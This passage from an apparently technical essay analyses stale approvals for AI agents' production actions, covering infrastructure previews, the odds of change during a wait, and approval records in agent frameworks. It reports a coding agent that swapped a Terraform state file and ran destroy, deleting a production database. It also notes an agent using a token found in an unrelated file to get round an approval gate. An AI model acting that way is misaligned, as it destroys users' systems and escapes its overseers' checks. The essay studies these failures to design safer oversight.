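The agent began deleting the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of objects. He did not notice when the agent replaced the current state file with the older one. The agent then switched to "terraform destroy", reasoning that this would be cleaner because Terraform had created the duplicates. That command destroys the objects listed in the state file, which now described the course platform, so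 it deleted the platform's database, network, load balancers and automatic snapshots. AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored the database 24 hours after the deletion.

Terraform acted correctly on the records it had, both when it planned to create everything and when it destroyed the platform. The state file, which lists the objects Terraform manages, had changed before the deletion, although the live platform had not. A saved plan might have prevented the loss. Terraform gives each new series of state snapshots a random lineage identifier, so the state file begun on the new computer should have had a different lineage from the old one. If the agent had saved a plan to destroy the duplicates before it swapped the files, Terraform should have rejected that plan afterwards. A plan made after the swap would have passed the lineage check, but it would have visibly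 listed the production database for deletion. According to Grigorev's timeline, the command that destroyed the platform ran with automatic approval.

Even with a correct state file, Terraform can misreport what exists if it checks the wrong place. In an exercise in HashiCorp's *Use refresh-only mode to sync Terraform state*, the reader changes the configured region, and Terraform then reports a running server as deleted. HashiCorp's *Running a Terraform code on HCP Terraform Enterprise* describes a similar problem, in which plans propose to create existing objects again because Terraform lacks permission to read them.

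In all these cases, the totals can reveal the error. Adding one website to an existing setup should destroy nothing and create only a few objects, and a script can stop any plan that exceeds these limits. Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared storage and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

### CloudFormation and the live configuration

CloudFormation is AWS's counterpart to Terraform. A user describes a group of resources, called a stack, in a template. To preview an update, the user creates a change set, which lists what CloudFormation would add, modify or delete. An ordinary change set compares the new template with the previous one, so it leaves out any changes somebody made by hand.

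AWS's *Safely Handle Configuration Drift with CloudFormation Drift-Aware Change Sets* gives an example of how a preview can mislead. A template gives a program 128 MB of memory. During an outage, an engineer raises this to 512 MB in the AWS console. Later, a colleague unaware of the change submits a template with 256 MB. An ordinary change set shows an increase from 128 to 256 MB, but the update would halve the memory in production and might bring the outage back.

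On 18 November, AWS (2025) introduced drift-aware change sets. When the user creates one, CloudFormation reads the resources' live configuration and shows it beside the old and new templates. In the example, the reviewer sees a cut from 512 to 256 and can correct the template before deployment.

AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets* lists gaps in the comparison. For resource types that do not support the comparison, including 27 named exceptions, CloudFormation compares templates instead. It also uses the previous deployment's values for passwords and other secrets. If the user has let AWS adjust a property automatically, such as the number of servers in a group, CloudFormation normally leaves the live value alone.

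The new drift-aware option changes the update as well as the preview. It brings every supported resource into line with the template, even resources that the new template doesn't alter. If a developer opened a port for debugging and forgot to close it, an ordinary change set for an unchanged template shows no changes, but a drift-aware one includes closing the port. That is usually welcome, but not if a colleague is using the port to deal with an emergency. An agent that chooses this option only for its better preview may therefore commit more changes than the user asked for.

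The commit reuses only part of the preview. According to AWS's *ExecuteChangeSet*, CloudFormation updates the stack from the template and settings that the user supplied for the change set. AWS's *DescribeChangeSet* explains a safeguard much like Terraform's, in which a change set becomes obsolete once somebody updates the stack. Editing a resource in the console does not update the stack, however, so an edit made after the preview would probably leave the change set available to execute.

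CloudFormation also checks a change set for common problems such as syntax errors, name conflicts and service limits. AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets* warns that an update can still fail during execution, for example because of a resource's own program logic. If a drift-aware update fails, CloudFormation returns the resources to their actual state before the update. In the memory example, it would restore 512 MB, not the 128 MB in the old template.

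### Kubernetes dry runs

Kubernetes runs programs on a group of machines called a cluster. A user submits a description of what should run, and background programs called controllers then start, stop or replace copies of programs until the cluster matches the description. In a server-side dry run, Kubernetes runs the request through every normal stage except storage. It applies the cluster's rules, fills in default values, validates the result and returns the object it would have stored. A client-side dry run is much weaker. In the design that Kubernetes (2018) published, it only prints the object that the user's client program would send.

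Much of what users care about happens after Kubernetes stores an object. Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, written for a system that runs web services on Kubernetes, points out that no controllers act during a dry run, no programs start and nothing contacts outside systems. If an agent wants to raise the number of copies of a program from 3 to 30 on a cluster with room for only 12, the dry run can succeed and return a description with 30 copies. In the real run, 18 would wait for space. A dry-run deletion also leaves out the clean-up tasks that controllers may have to finish before Kubernetes removes an object.

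Groups of changes are harder to preview. Kubernetes' command-line tool sends a separate request for each object, and a dry run saves none of the results. If an agent previews a new namespace (a named section of the cluster) together with a program to run in it, the request for the program fails because the namespace does not exist yet. A dry run can also succeed when the real changes would fail, because two requests may each fit within a quota but together exceed it. And Kubernetes rejects a dry run if the request would trigger a rule-checking component with side effects, so a failed dry run does not always mean that the real request would fail.

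Kubernetes evaluates the commit from the beginning as a new request. Values such as unique identifiers will differ from those in the dry run, so an agent should not rely on the dry-run values. A dry run requires the same permissions as the real change, so an operator cannot use Kubernetes' permissions to limit an agent to previews. A request is a dry run only if it sets "dryRun=All". If it contains "dryRun" without a value, Kubernetes makes the real change, much as an empty parameter in Cloudflare's clean-up program selected every prefix.

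### Systems that nobody can copy

An agent that issues a refund through a payment company changes that company's records, which its customers cannot copy for a test. The same is true of an airline's seat inventory or a supplier's stock records. Even a complete copy would leave out other buyers, who may take the last seat while the agent is testing. A company can copy its own mailing list or its machines' settings, but it cannot copy the people who receive the emails or the machines themselves.

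Many outside services offer a test mode with invented data. Like other staging systems, it can show that a refund request has the right format, but not that a particular payment is still refundable.

The agent can still preview what it will send. For a refund, the preview should show the exact request and a fresh check of the facts behind it. If the customer paid 80 dollars and has already had 30 back, the approver should see that at most 50 dollars can still be refunded. For a mailing, the preview should show the full list of recipients and some finished messages, including those for recipients with unusual names or missing details.

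Some services offer a price quote that is valid for a fixed time, or a hold that reserves a seat or an amount of money before the final purchase. A hold is better than reading the current availability or balance, because the other company agrees to keep the seat or money available until the hold expires. But placing a hold is an action in production, and it can tie up a customer's money. Where a service offers neither, the agent can send one message or issue one refund, with the same approval as any other commit, and inspect the result before continuing.

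### Which preview suits which action

| Kind of action | Most informative preview | Remaining blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Changing infrastructure with Terraform | A saved plan with a full refresh, made from a shared state file | Objects outside Terraform, and changes by hand after the plan |
| Changing infrastructure with CloudFormation | A drift-aware change set | Unsupported resource types, later changes by hand, and failures during execution |
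| Changing a Kubernetes object | A server-side dry run | What controllers do afterwards, and whether the program starts |
| Changing many rows or a database's structure | A trial run on a fresh branch, with outgoing messages redirected to a log | Other users' activity, and changes since the branch |
| Changing a few rows that set off no further changes | A read-only query that returns each row's identifier and the facts that justify the change | Changes since the query |
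| Sending messages to customers | The full recipient list and finished sample messages | Errors in messages outside the sample, and changes in customers' circumstances |
| Paying, refunding or ordering through another company | The exact request with a fresh reading of the facts, or a quote or hold if available | The other company's decision, and anything the quote or hold does not cover |

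## How likely production is to change during the wait

A preview cannot show changes that happen after it is generated. The probability that such a change affects a waiting action depends on how long the action waits and how often the facts behind it change. An engineer can measure both and use them to estimate that probability.

Suppose that relevant changes arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate of r per minute, and that the wait lasts t minutes. Divide the wait into n short slices. Each slice has a chance of about rt/n of containing a change, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − rt/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one change is therefore

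1 − e^(−rt)

In the account example, 37 sign-ins and 12 newly dormant accounts make 49 changes to the list in 220 minutes, or about 0.22 a minute. The chance that the list changes is about 20 per cent within one minute, 50 per cent within just over three minutes and 89 per cent within ten, and a change is practically certain over the full 220 minutes.

The formula also gives an expiry time for an approval. To keep the chance of a change at or below p, the wait can last at most

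t = −ln(1 − p) / r

For a 1 per cent risk of change, the wait can last only about 2.7 seconds, and no manager can read the list and answer that fast. An expiry time in the approval record can still block a week-old approval, but it can't reliably keep an approval of the whole list up to date.

### How finely to divide an approval

The limit is so short because the calculation treats the whole approval as stale after a single sign-in. For any one listed account, the risk over the entire wait is only 37 in 41,200, or about 0.09 per cent. The table shows the cases in between for an agent that deletes by account number. It leaves out the 12 newly dormant accounts because they are not on the approved list.

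| Accounts that stand or fall together | Chance of at least one sign-in in 220 minutes | Longest wait for a 1 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09% | 41 hours |
| 10 | 0.9% | 4.1 hours |
| 100 | 8.6% | 25 minutes |
| 1,000 | 59% | 2.5 minutes |
| 41,200 | practically 100% | 3.6 seconds |

Dividing the approval limits how much each sign-in invalidates, although the number of sign-ins is still 37 in every row. The manager can still approve the whole list at once, as long as the approval treats each account separately and the agent can drop the accounts that have changed. The agent then skips 37 accounts and deletes the other 41,163.

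This works because deleting one dormant account does not depend on the state of another. The daily credit limit that Peng and Wu describe cannot be divided this way, since every transfer draws on the same total. The relevant rate for a shared premise like that is how often anyone changes the total.

### Measuring the rate, and when the formula fails

An engineer can estimate r by running the preview twice and comparing the lists account by account, not just their totals. This still misses an account that becomes dormant after the first run and signs in before the second, so a log of changes is better if one exists.

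Even if the log shows no relevant changes, the rate may still be too high. The rule that gave a limit of 3/n for n trials without a failure also puts r below roughly 3/T per hour after T quiet hours. Ten quiet hours are thus compatible with 0.3 changes an hour, which would give a four-hour wait a 70 per cent risk of a change. The engineer would need about 50 days without a change to lower the limit on that risk to 1 per cent.

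The 12 newly dormant accounts do not fit the formula well, because the agent could have predicted them from dates already in the database. At 10:00 it could have listed every account that would pass 24 months of inactivity by 13:40 unless its owner signed in. Only the sign-ins are unpredictable, and they give a risk of about 15 per cent a minute by themselves.

The rate of sign-ins may also vary over time. If the company emails its dormant customers at noon to warn them about the deletion, many may sign in within the hour, and a rate measured that morning would then be far too low. If the engineer knows how the rate varies, they can replace rt with the number of changes expected during that wait.

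Changes can also come in groups. If the 49 changes had arrived as seven bursts of seven, the chance of a change in one minute would be about 3 per cent instead of 20, but each burst would affect seven accounts. A scheduled job that updates every account is an extreme case, because one run can make the entire list stale.

An average rate of change understates the risk if approvals take longest when production is changing fastest. This happens during an outage, when approvers are busy and answer late while their colleagues change the live system by hand.

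### Seconds between two tool calls

Lilienthal and Hong provide the main measurements for the short gaps inside an agent's run. They built their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, from the 97 tasks in AgentDojo by removing tasks about planted instructions and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They judged 56 of these vulnerable to such gaps and tested three defences, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent's model.

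One defence rewrites the user's request before the agent sees it. For example, "Check if file X exists. If it does, open it" becomes a request to open the file only if it exists at the time of access. Rewriting cut vulnerable plans from 55 to 53 out of 66, and no safe plan became vulnerable. Lilienthal and Hong suggest that the requests were too explicit to leave the agent much choice. The tools probably matter as well, because an agent with separate tools for reading and writing still makes two calls when the request is better worded.

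Another defence is a monitor that stops the agent during a run before it completes a risky pair of calls. GPT-4o chose the pairs from the tool descriptions, marking each one in which the first call might check something that the second relies on. The monitor caught 25 per cent of the vulnerable cases in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14 per cent in the agent's own plans. The human labellers also considered what the user wanted, which the tool descriptions do not show.

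The remaining defence replaces a marked pair with a single fused tool that makes both calls one after the other. Lilienthal and Hong timed this defence by itself only in the Slack tasks, where it shortened the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. The gap shrank because the model no longer had to interpret the first result before making the second call. At the rate in the account example, that would cut the risk from about 0.6 to 0.03 per cent.

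The paper calls fused calls atomic, but something can still change within 0.07 seconds. The fused tool may also recheck the wrong fact. In a logged example, a user asks the agent to find the channel where Alice asked about a coffee mug and reply there. The agent lists the channels, reads their messages and writes its reply. The fused tool then lists the channels again and sends the reply without rereading the messages. If Alice had found the mug in the meantime, the agent would still tell her where it was. Fusing also doesn't help when a manager has to read the first result before the second call.

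With all three defences together, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability reportedly fell from 12 to 8 per cent. The 12 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the 55 of 66 plans (83 per cent) that were vulnerable. It may include only the runs that the monitor flagged, but the paper gives no counts for the combined test.

The monitor's other score supports this reading. Its AUC on the agent's own plans was 0.57, where guessing scores 0.5. For a detector that only answers yes or no, the AUC is the average of the share of vulnerable cases it flags and the share of safe cases it does not flag. A catch rate of 14 per cent and an AUC of 0.57 therefore imply almost no false alarms. The monitor would have flagged about 8 of the 55 vulnerable plans, and 8 is 12 per cent of 66. The fall to 8 per cent would then mean about five flagged runs instead of eight, and would show little about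 the many vulnerable runs that the monitor missed.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may plan differently or mark risky pairs more accurately. The 1.70-second gap also depends on the model, and will be longer for one that reasons at length before each call. The count of 56 tasks depends less on the model because it comes from human judgement of AgentDojo's reference solutions.

### Hours between testing and merging code

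Software development offers better data on long waits. A developer tests a change against a copy of the shared code, then often waits for a colleague to review it before merging it into the main branch, the version the company builds its software from. Between the test and the merge, other people merge their own changes. A merge does not always reach production at once, but the gap between check and action is similar.

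*Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) studied a year of changes to Uber's iPhone and Android apps. The further a change lagged behind the main branch when its developer submitted it, the more likely it was to break that branch, for example by causing compile errors or test failures. Changes that lagged by one to ten hours had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of doing so.

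A steady rate does not fit Uber's figures well. If a change that is one hour old has a 10 per cent chance of causing a breakage, a steady rate implies a 65 per cent chance after ten hours, far more than Uber observed. Some breakages probably had nothing to do with the change's age, and fewer colleagues merge code overnight. Engineers should therefore measure the risk over the time approvals actually take, instead of extrapolating from a shorter wait.

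Ananthanarayanan and colleagues also looked at changes that were pending at the same time and touched the same parts of the code. They counted a real conflict when a change worked alone and the others worked without it, but together they broke the main branch. The chance of a real conflict was 5 per cent with two such changes and 40 per cent with 16. If each of the 15 others had added an independent risk of 5 per cent, the chance with 16 would have been 54 per cent.

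Testing each change separately cannot reveal such conflicts. Before Uber launched a new version of its rider app, developers merged hundreds of changes within minutes. Each had passed its own tests, but together they made the app much slower, and engineers spent several hours finding the ones responsible.

Uber's figures come from human developers, and agents can raise the rate of change considerably. Anthropic (2026) reported that it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September, or about 21 a minute. Most of these merges will not affect a given change awaiting release. But if one in 1,000 does, and merges arrive evenly through the day, the risk of at least one such merge during a 30-minute wait would have risen from about 5 per cent in May to 46 per cent in September.

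### Conflicts between agents' changes

On the code-hosting site GitHub, developers and agents propose changes as pull requests, which others can review before merging. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents from December 2024 to July 2025. Of these, 79.4 per cent were open at the same time as another agent-written pull request in the same project.

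To see how often such changes conflict, they took one pair from each of 747 projects and tried to merge the two changes, which they could do for 716 pairs. Git, the software that combines the changes, reported a conflict in 19.8 per cent of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7 per cent of pairs from different products. The lower rate is more typical, because only 0.5 per cent of all simultaneous pairs came from different products. About 42 per cent of the conflicts concerned whole files, for instance when one agent had edited a file that the other had deleted.

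Git compares only text, so the true conflict rate is probably higher. One agent may change a function so that it needs an extra input, while another adds code that calls the function in the old way. If the two edits are in different files, Git merges them without complaint and the program fails. Conflicts that Git does report are less dangerous, because it refuses to merge until somebody resolves them. (How agents should resolve them is a matter for concurrency control.)

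Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, compared agents' pull requests with the main code instead of with one another. They simulated 107,026 merges and found conflicts in 27.67 per cent. This is not the rate for all agent-written changes, because the sample includes only pull requests that were still open or had been closed without being merged. It leaves out all merged pull requests, including any whose author had first resolved a conflict.

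The conflict rate also rose with the size of the pull request, from about 10 per cent at around 2 changed lines to nearly 30 per cent at around 25, and levelled off at 32 to 33 per cent for medium-sized ones. This fits the lesson from the account list, since a small change depends on less of the surrounding code. But Ogenrwot and Businge did not separate the effect of size from that of waiting time, and larger changes may have conflicted more often because they waited longer.

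### How long agents' changes wait

Many agent-written changes hardly wait. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that 57.7 per cent of merged agent pull requests in popular public projects had merged within six minutes of opening. For those that drew a review or comment, the median time to merge was 2.2 hours. The data end in July 2025.

A short wait can mean that nobody checked the change closely. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that half of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9 per cent of people's. It also found that agents' changes merged several times faster, although waits were growing for both groups. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found shorter waits for agents too, but judged the overall difference negligible.

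Average waiting times across projects are a poor guide to the wait in any one project. After accounting for the type of change, the agent and the project's visible features, Russo attributed about two-fifths of the remaining variation in waiting time to differences between projects. Waits can also change quickly within a single company. At the startup in Manji's *Who Approved This?* (2026), the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours after the company tightened its review rules. Several other parts of the process changed in the same weeks, so the rules may not have been the only cause.

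Manji also counted stale approvals directly and found that GitHub had cancelled 106 approvals, on 84 of 332 pull requests (about 25%), because the code changed after a reviewer approved it. The cancellations don't show whether those changes mattered.

A company can collect similar data on its agents' other actions by storing each preview with its approval, repeating the preview just before the commit, and recording the length of the wait and any relevant differences. After a few hundred approvals, it could estimate the risk for a typical wait from its own records, without assuming a steady rate of change.

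## Tying an approval to one action in one state

A company can compare production with what a manager approved only if the approval contains enough detail. Often the approval is just a click in an interface or a line in a log. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log entry such as "Alice approved" does not identify what Alice approved or which version of the company's policy applied. Such an entry is not enough for an investigator to tell whether an agent went beyond the approval, or for a program to decide whether to let an action run.

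### What the record should contain

| Field | Entry for the account deletion | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action and arguments | Delete the accounts and their orders, with farewell emails turned off | The agent leaves emails on, and 41,200 customers get one |
| Target | The production database's address and the 41,200 account numbers | The agent deletes other accounts, or works on another database |
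| Premises, with versions | Each account's last sign-in time, as read at 10:00 | The agent deletes 37 accounts whose owners have come back |
| Approver | The manager's identity, and the version of the permissions in force | The approval comes from somebody with no authority over customer data |
| Expiry | 18:00 the same day | A job stuck in a queue runs a month later, after the company has dropped the plan |
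| Single use | An approval number that the system marks as used | The company restores an account at its owner's request, and a retry deletes it again |

Some actions need further entries. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) adds any steps that must finish first, such as a backup, and a check that nobody has cancelled the job.

If the arguments are long, the record can hold a hash of them, which is a short code computed from the arguments that in practice changes whenever they do. The system can then compare the hash of the approved arguments with the hash of those the agent submits. But an agent can write the same request in several ways, for example with its fields in a different order, so *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) converts each request to a standard form before computing the hash. In the paper's example, three versions of an email request produce the same hash,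 although one has an extra space at the end of the message. A lost space is harmless in most emails but can break a program, so the conversion should remove only differences that cannot matter for that kind of action.

Deciding which versions to record is harder. Many databases can give each row a version number that rises with every edit. If the approval depends on that number, an account drops off the list when its owner corrects a postal address. The last sign-in time is a better choice because it changes only when the premise of the approval might have changed. A version number that covers too much can also cause an agent to invalidate its own approvals. In one of Santos-Grueiro's test cases, an agent gets approval for two updates to a ticket at version 7. The first update raises the version to 8, so the other approval no longer matches. If the reviewer meant to allow both updates, they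 should be recorded as one action.

All the fields must also come from the same approval. Santos-Grueiro gives an example in which approval 3 allows a change to a ticket at version 7, and the ticket then moves to version 8. Approval 4 allows the change at version 8, but its approver withdraws it. Nobody withdraws approval 3. A program that tests each field separately finds an approval still in force (number 3) and an approval for the current version (number 4), so it lets the change through. Yet no approval in force covers version 8. If J stands for an approval and f for a field, the program has tested

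∀f ∃J: J passes f

(for every field, some approval passes), when it should have tested

∃J ∀f: J passes f

For an action to go ahead, a single approval must pass for every field. This test still allows the action if one of two approvals has become stale but the other is fully valid. The error is to let different approvals satisfy different fields, which can allow an action that no single approval covers. One remedy is to label each piece of evidence with its approval's number and reject any mixture. Santos-Grueiro found this error only in constructed cases, not in reported flaws.

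Permissions can change during the wait even if nobody edits the policy. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading system that authorizes an agent's order while the agent's permissions are at version 41, then queues it. New evidence then leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. A program that treats everything in the queue as already approved would still carry out the order, while one that compares the versions would refuse it and require fresh authorization.

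The system should check an approval's expiry at commit, because the job may sit in a queue even after a manager answers promptly. Developers have to set their own limit where the framework allows very long waits, as Cloudflare's does. An expiry mainly protects against changes that no listed premise covers, since it cannot keep a list that changes often up to date.

When one service keeps the approvals and another carries out the action, an expiry time limits how long a withdrawn approval can still take effect. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a permit for one exact action on one version of the record, and the other service accepts the permit once. If the manager then withdraws the approval, the permit still works until it expires. If the permit lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the correct time, the action can happen at most τ + 2ε seconds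 after the approval service issues the permit. For a 10-second permit and clocks accurate to 0.1 seconds, that is 10.2 seconds.

To make each approval usable only once, Fatmi attaches the "used" marker to the hash of the action. In a test, 64 parallel workers handled a million copies of one request, and the action never ran twice. But two legitimate actions can be identical. A customer with two broken cups may be due two 10-dollar refunds, and the second refund would have the same hash as a retry of the first. Giving each approval its own number would distinguish the two.

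The marker must also outlast the approval. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes tools that store a request's result for 24 hours by default and return it if the request is repeated. If an approval stayed usable for a week and nothing else recorded its use, a retry on the third day would run the action again.

### Approving a list or a rule

The manager in the account example can approve deleting either the 41,200 accounts on the morning's list or whichever accounts match the rule that produced it when the deletion runs. By 13:40, these are different sets of accounts.

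| What the agent deletes at 13:40 | Accounts deleted | Active again | Never reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every account on the approved list | 41,200 | 37 | 0 |
| Every account that matches the rule now | 41,175 | 0 | 12 |
| Accounts on the list that still match the rule | 41,163 | 0 | 0 |

The list's errors are probably worse here, because they affect 37 people who used the service that day. The 12 unreviewed accounts at least meet the criterion the manager accepted. But if the review is meant to find exceptions, such as accounts involved in a legal dispute, the 12 could include one.

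If the manager has agreed that the agent may drop accounts from the list, it can delete only those that pass both tests. But if the action is to post a set of bookkeeping entries that must add up to zero, a single stale entry should stop the whole action, since leaving one out makes the rest incorrect.

Part of the difference arises because "inactive for 24 months" depends on when the query runs. If the manager instead approves the deletion of accounts with no sign-in since 10:00 on the same date two years earlier, the 12 extra accounts do not match at 13:40, and the rule also selects 41,163. But a fixed date does not fully replace the list. If a colleague imports old customer records at noon, the rule will include them even though nobody has reviewed them.

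Approving a rule makes sense when a job runs every night and nobody could read every list. The record should then contain the exact query, the exceptions, an expiry and a maximum number of accounts. A maximum of 42,000 would stop the job if a bug made all 5,000,000 accounts match, but it would not detect the 12 new accounts, because the total has gone down.

People may also approve a rule without quite meaning to. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is working. A single coding task can trigger dozens of requests, and users tire of them. The "always allow" button spares them the interruptions, but Wang and colleagues warn that it silently widens what the agent may do.

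OpenAI's software kit for building agents has a comparable option, "always_approve", which extends an approval to every later call to the same tool in that run, even if a developer saves and reloads the run. If a manager chose it while approving the deletion of one test account, the agent could delete any other account during that run without asking. A narrower rule could keep the database and the 24-month condition fixed and let only the account numbers vary.

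### Restoring the call or deciding again

After approval, a system can carry out the call it saved or first check whether the call is still acceptable. Pan and Hou's design, which they built into a production system for managing work orders, restores the saved call. When a call needs approval, the system stores the tool's name, the parameters, the records it has identified and its risk assessment. Once the approver agrees, it resumes from where it stopped, which is meant to rule out "parameter drift".

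The main argument for this design is that the system runs the same call the approver saw. Suppose a user asks for a repair at "the downtown branch", and the system identifies this as store 7. While the approver is reading, the company opens another branch downtown. The restored call still goes to store 7, whereas a model rewriting the call might choose the new branch or word the request differently. The design is also simple, because nobody has to write rules for another check.

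The call's arguments stay the same, but the facts behind them may change. Store 7 could close during the wait. If the saved argument is a rule, even the target can change, as in the account deletion. The risk assessment can also become outdated. Pan and Hou raise an action's risk level if it affects more than ten records, and a call that would have affected nine when the approver saw it may affect twelve at commit. Their experiment measured how often agents completed 50 tasks, not how the system handled outdated approvals.

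In Fatmi's design, the system records an approval as a new fact and evaluates the action again. It can then permit the action, deny it, or wait for more information. In Peng and Wu's credit example, another agent may spend the team's last credit while a manager is considering a transfer. Restoring the call after approval would then exceed the daily limit. Evaluating the transfer again would block it, provided the evaluation uses the current total.

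*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a similar step in PunkGo, a program that checks and records agents' actions. After approval, PunkGo resubmits the original action from the beginning and checks that the agent is still active and still has the necessary permissions, including any temporary authorization with a budget. It skips only the rule that required approval, which would otherwise trigger another request. If the developer has set a deadline and nobody answers by then, PunkGo treats the request as rejected. The agent, not PunkGo, runs the commands and submits the results, so the new check protects production only if the agent's tools wait for it.

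Neither Fatmi nor Zhang asks the model to write the call again. Both keep the original call, as Pan and Hou do, and add a decision before it runs. What that decision catches depends on the rules behind it:

| Change during the wait | Restored call | New decision on the same call |
|---|---|---|
| The company withdraws the agent's permission | Runs, unless the tool itself checks | Refused in both designs |
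| Another agent uses up the budget | Runs | Refused if the rules test the current total |
| 37 customers on the approved list sign in | Deletes their accounts | Deletes them too, unless the rules test the last sign-in |

PunkGo's permission checks would not stop the 37 deletions, because the agent is still allowed to delete accounts. Fatmi's evaluation could stop them only if someone had written the sign-in condition into the policy.

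A restored call is enough when the facts it depends on are very unlikely to change during the wait, as with posting a fixed notice on an internal page. A new decision is worth the effort when those facts can change and someone can write a rule to check them. However, it sends some approved actions back for another review, and overly broad rules make this happen more often. During an outage, refusing an approved restart because a colleague edited an unrelated setting could do more harm than acting on the stale approval.

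### What agent frameworks check

Santos-Grueiro examined what three widely used frameworks tie an approval to. Of the three, OpenAI's Agents SDK, in version 0.23.1, ties approvals most closely to the action. Just before a tool runs, the SDK looks for a decision matching the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments, so an approval to refund 10 dollars does not cover a refund of 100. But the fingerprint contains nothing about the outside world, so it would stay the same if the customer had already received the money another way.

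In version 1.4.4, LangChain's approval component matches decisions to waiting calls by their position in a list. It does not recheck the approval policy or the state of outside systems when the tool runs. According to LangChain's documentation, developers should return the decisions in the order the calls appeared. If a review screen sorts the calls by amount and returns the decisions in that order, an approval meant for a small refund can release a large one.

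Version 1.4.6 added a mode in which each call has its own identifier. LangChain recommends it for new agents and plans to make it the default. The new mode can still run an approved call twice. If a reviewer sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the valid answers can run while their requests still appear to be waiting. Answering those requests again runs the tools a second time.

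Developers can also attach a condition that determines which calls need approval, and LangChain evaluates it again when the agent resumes. Suppose calls need approval only outside office hours. An agent requests approval at 7:50, and a reviewer rejects the call at 9:05, during office hours. The call no longer meets the condition for approval, so LangChain ignores the rejection and runs the tool. According to the documentation, the condition must give the same result both times. The error occurs because LangChain rechecks whether the call needs approval, when it would be more useful to check whether the action is still acceptable.

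OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, carries out every waiting action once the user confirms, and Santos-Grueiro found that version 1.47.0 does not recheck outside state. The sample program in OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation* asks for a single yes or no for all waiting actions. For each action, it shows the model's summary, if there is one, and the first 100 characters of the action. That is enough for about a dozen seven-digit account numbers, so a manager using this screen would approve a list of 41,200 accounts after seeing almost none of it. A developer can replace the screen. Recording the full arguments would not solve the problem, because the record would cover accounts that the approver was never shown.

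### Approvals in security advisories

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 vendor security advisories for flaws that such gaps caused in three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval never covered what the product carried out, even though nothing changed between approval and execution. For example, the approval screen left out part of a command, or the product saved an approval without the arguments or the machine it was for. In the other five, something such as a script's contents or the operator's policy changed after the approval, but the product still treated the approval as valid.

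Vendors classed four of those five flaws, and none of the 12, as time-of-check to time-of-use errors, so a team that looks only for timing errors could overlook most of the cases in this collection. Comparing the full action with what the approver saw would probably have prevented many of the 12, but it would not detect a rewritten script with the same name unless the record also contained a hash of the script. Each fix checks one fact, usually at execution, so it does not show that the product checks the other fields of an approval.

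The counts do not measure how common either kind of error is. One product accounts for 13 of the 17 advisories, and Santos-Grueiro left out four cases that were open to dispute. Stale approvals caused by everyday changes are probably underrepresented, because a vendor is unlikely to issue a security advisory when, for example, a customer signs in while a manager is reading a list.

### The four conditions of Guarded Commits

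Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a stricter arrangement for actions that are hard to undo, such as merging an agent's code into a protected branch. Only a small program called an adapter holds the credential for the action. The agent has to ask the adapter, which performs the merge only if a stored approval meets four conditions:

1. The workflow passed through an approval step that its plan accepts for the route it took. An approval on another route does not count.
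2. The approver decided under the policy version and the set of earlier approvals that the system fixed at the start of the transaction.
3. The code to be merged has the same hash as the approved code. If the reviewer edited it, the record also contains hashes of the original and the edit.
4. If the system reused an earlier decision, the new case matches the old one and the reviewer's credentials are still sufficient. An automatic rule must pass its own declared checks. The system writes a new record each time it reuses a decision.

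The adapter accepts each decision only once per transaction. The arrangement fails if the agent can get the credential another way, as the PocketOS agent did when it found a token in an unrelated file. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that popular coding agents can typically access the user's credentials when they run commands.

None of the conditions requires the adapter to read production again. In the account example, the list at 13:40 has the same hash as the approved list, so the adapter would delete all 41,200 accounts, including the 37 that are active again. Fixing the policy at the start makes it possible to reconstruct a decision later, but the commit would still go ahead if the company tightened the policy during the wait. To guard against stale premises, a developer would have to add the last sign-in times to the record and have the adapter compare them with the current ones.

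Bindschaedler and colleagues tested parts of the design by replaying 271,035 records of past decisions: 33,056 reviews of agents' code, 236,532 edited machine translations and 1,447 responses to writing suggestions. For all 252,386 records that included the item the person had reviewed or produced, the system recomputed the same hash from the stored content. This is good evidence that the records can preserve content intact, which an auditor needs. The replay did not test whether the adapter would block a wrong or outdated action, because it committed nothing to a live system.

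The evidence for the other checks is more limited. The researchers tested the program that checks approval routes on 999 artificial plans, some with a missing, wrong or incomplete approval step, and it judged all of them correctly. The past records contained no proof of the reviewer's credentials, so the researchers tested that check with made-up credentials. They did not compare the design with an approval system in use.

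In the replay, the system could have skipped 0.9 per cent of the code reviews, 16.8 per cent of the translation reviews and 72 per cent of the decisions on writing suggestions by reusing decisions from matching cases. But in about 38 per cent of the skipped writing cases, the person's actual decision differed from the reused one. The system treated two cases as matching if they had the same preceding text, prompt template and policy version, even if the suggestions differed, so a decision on one suggestion could carry over to another.

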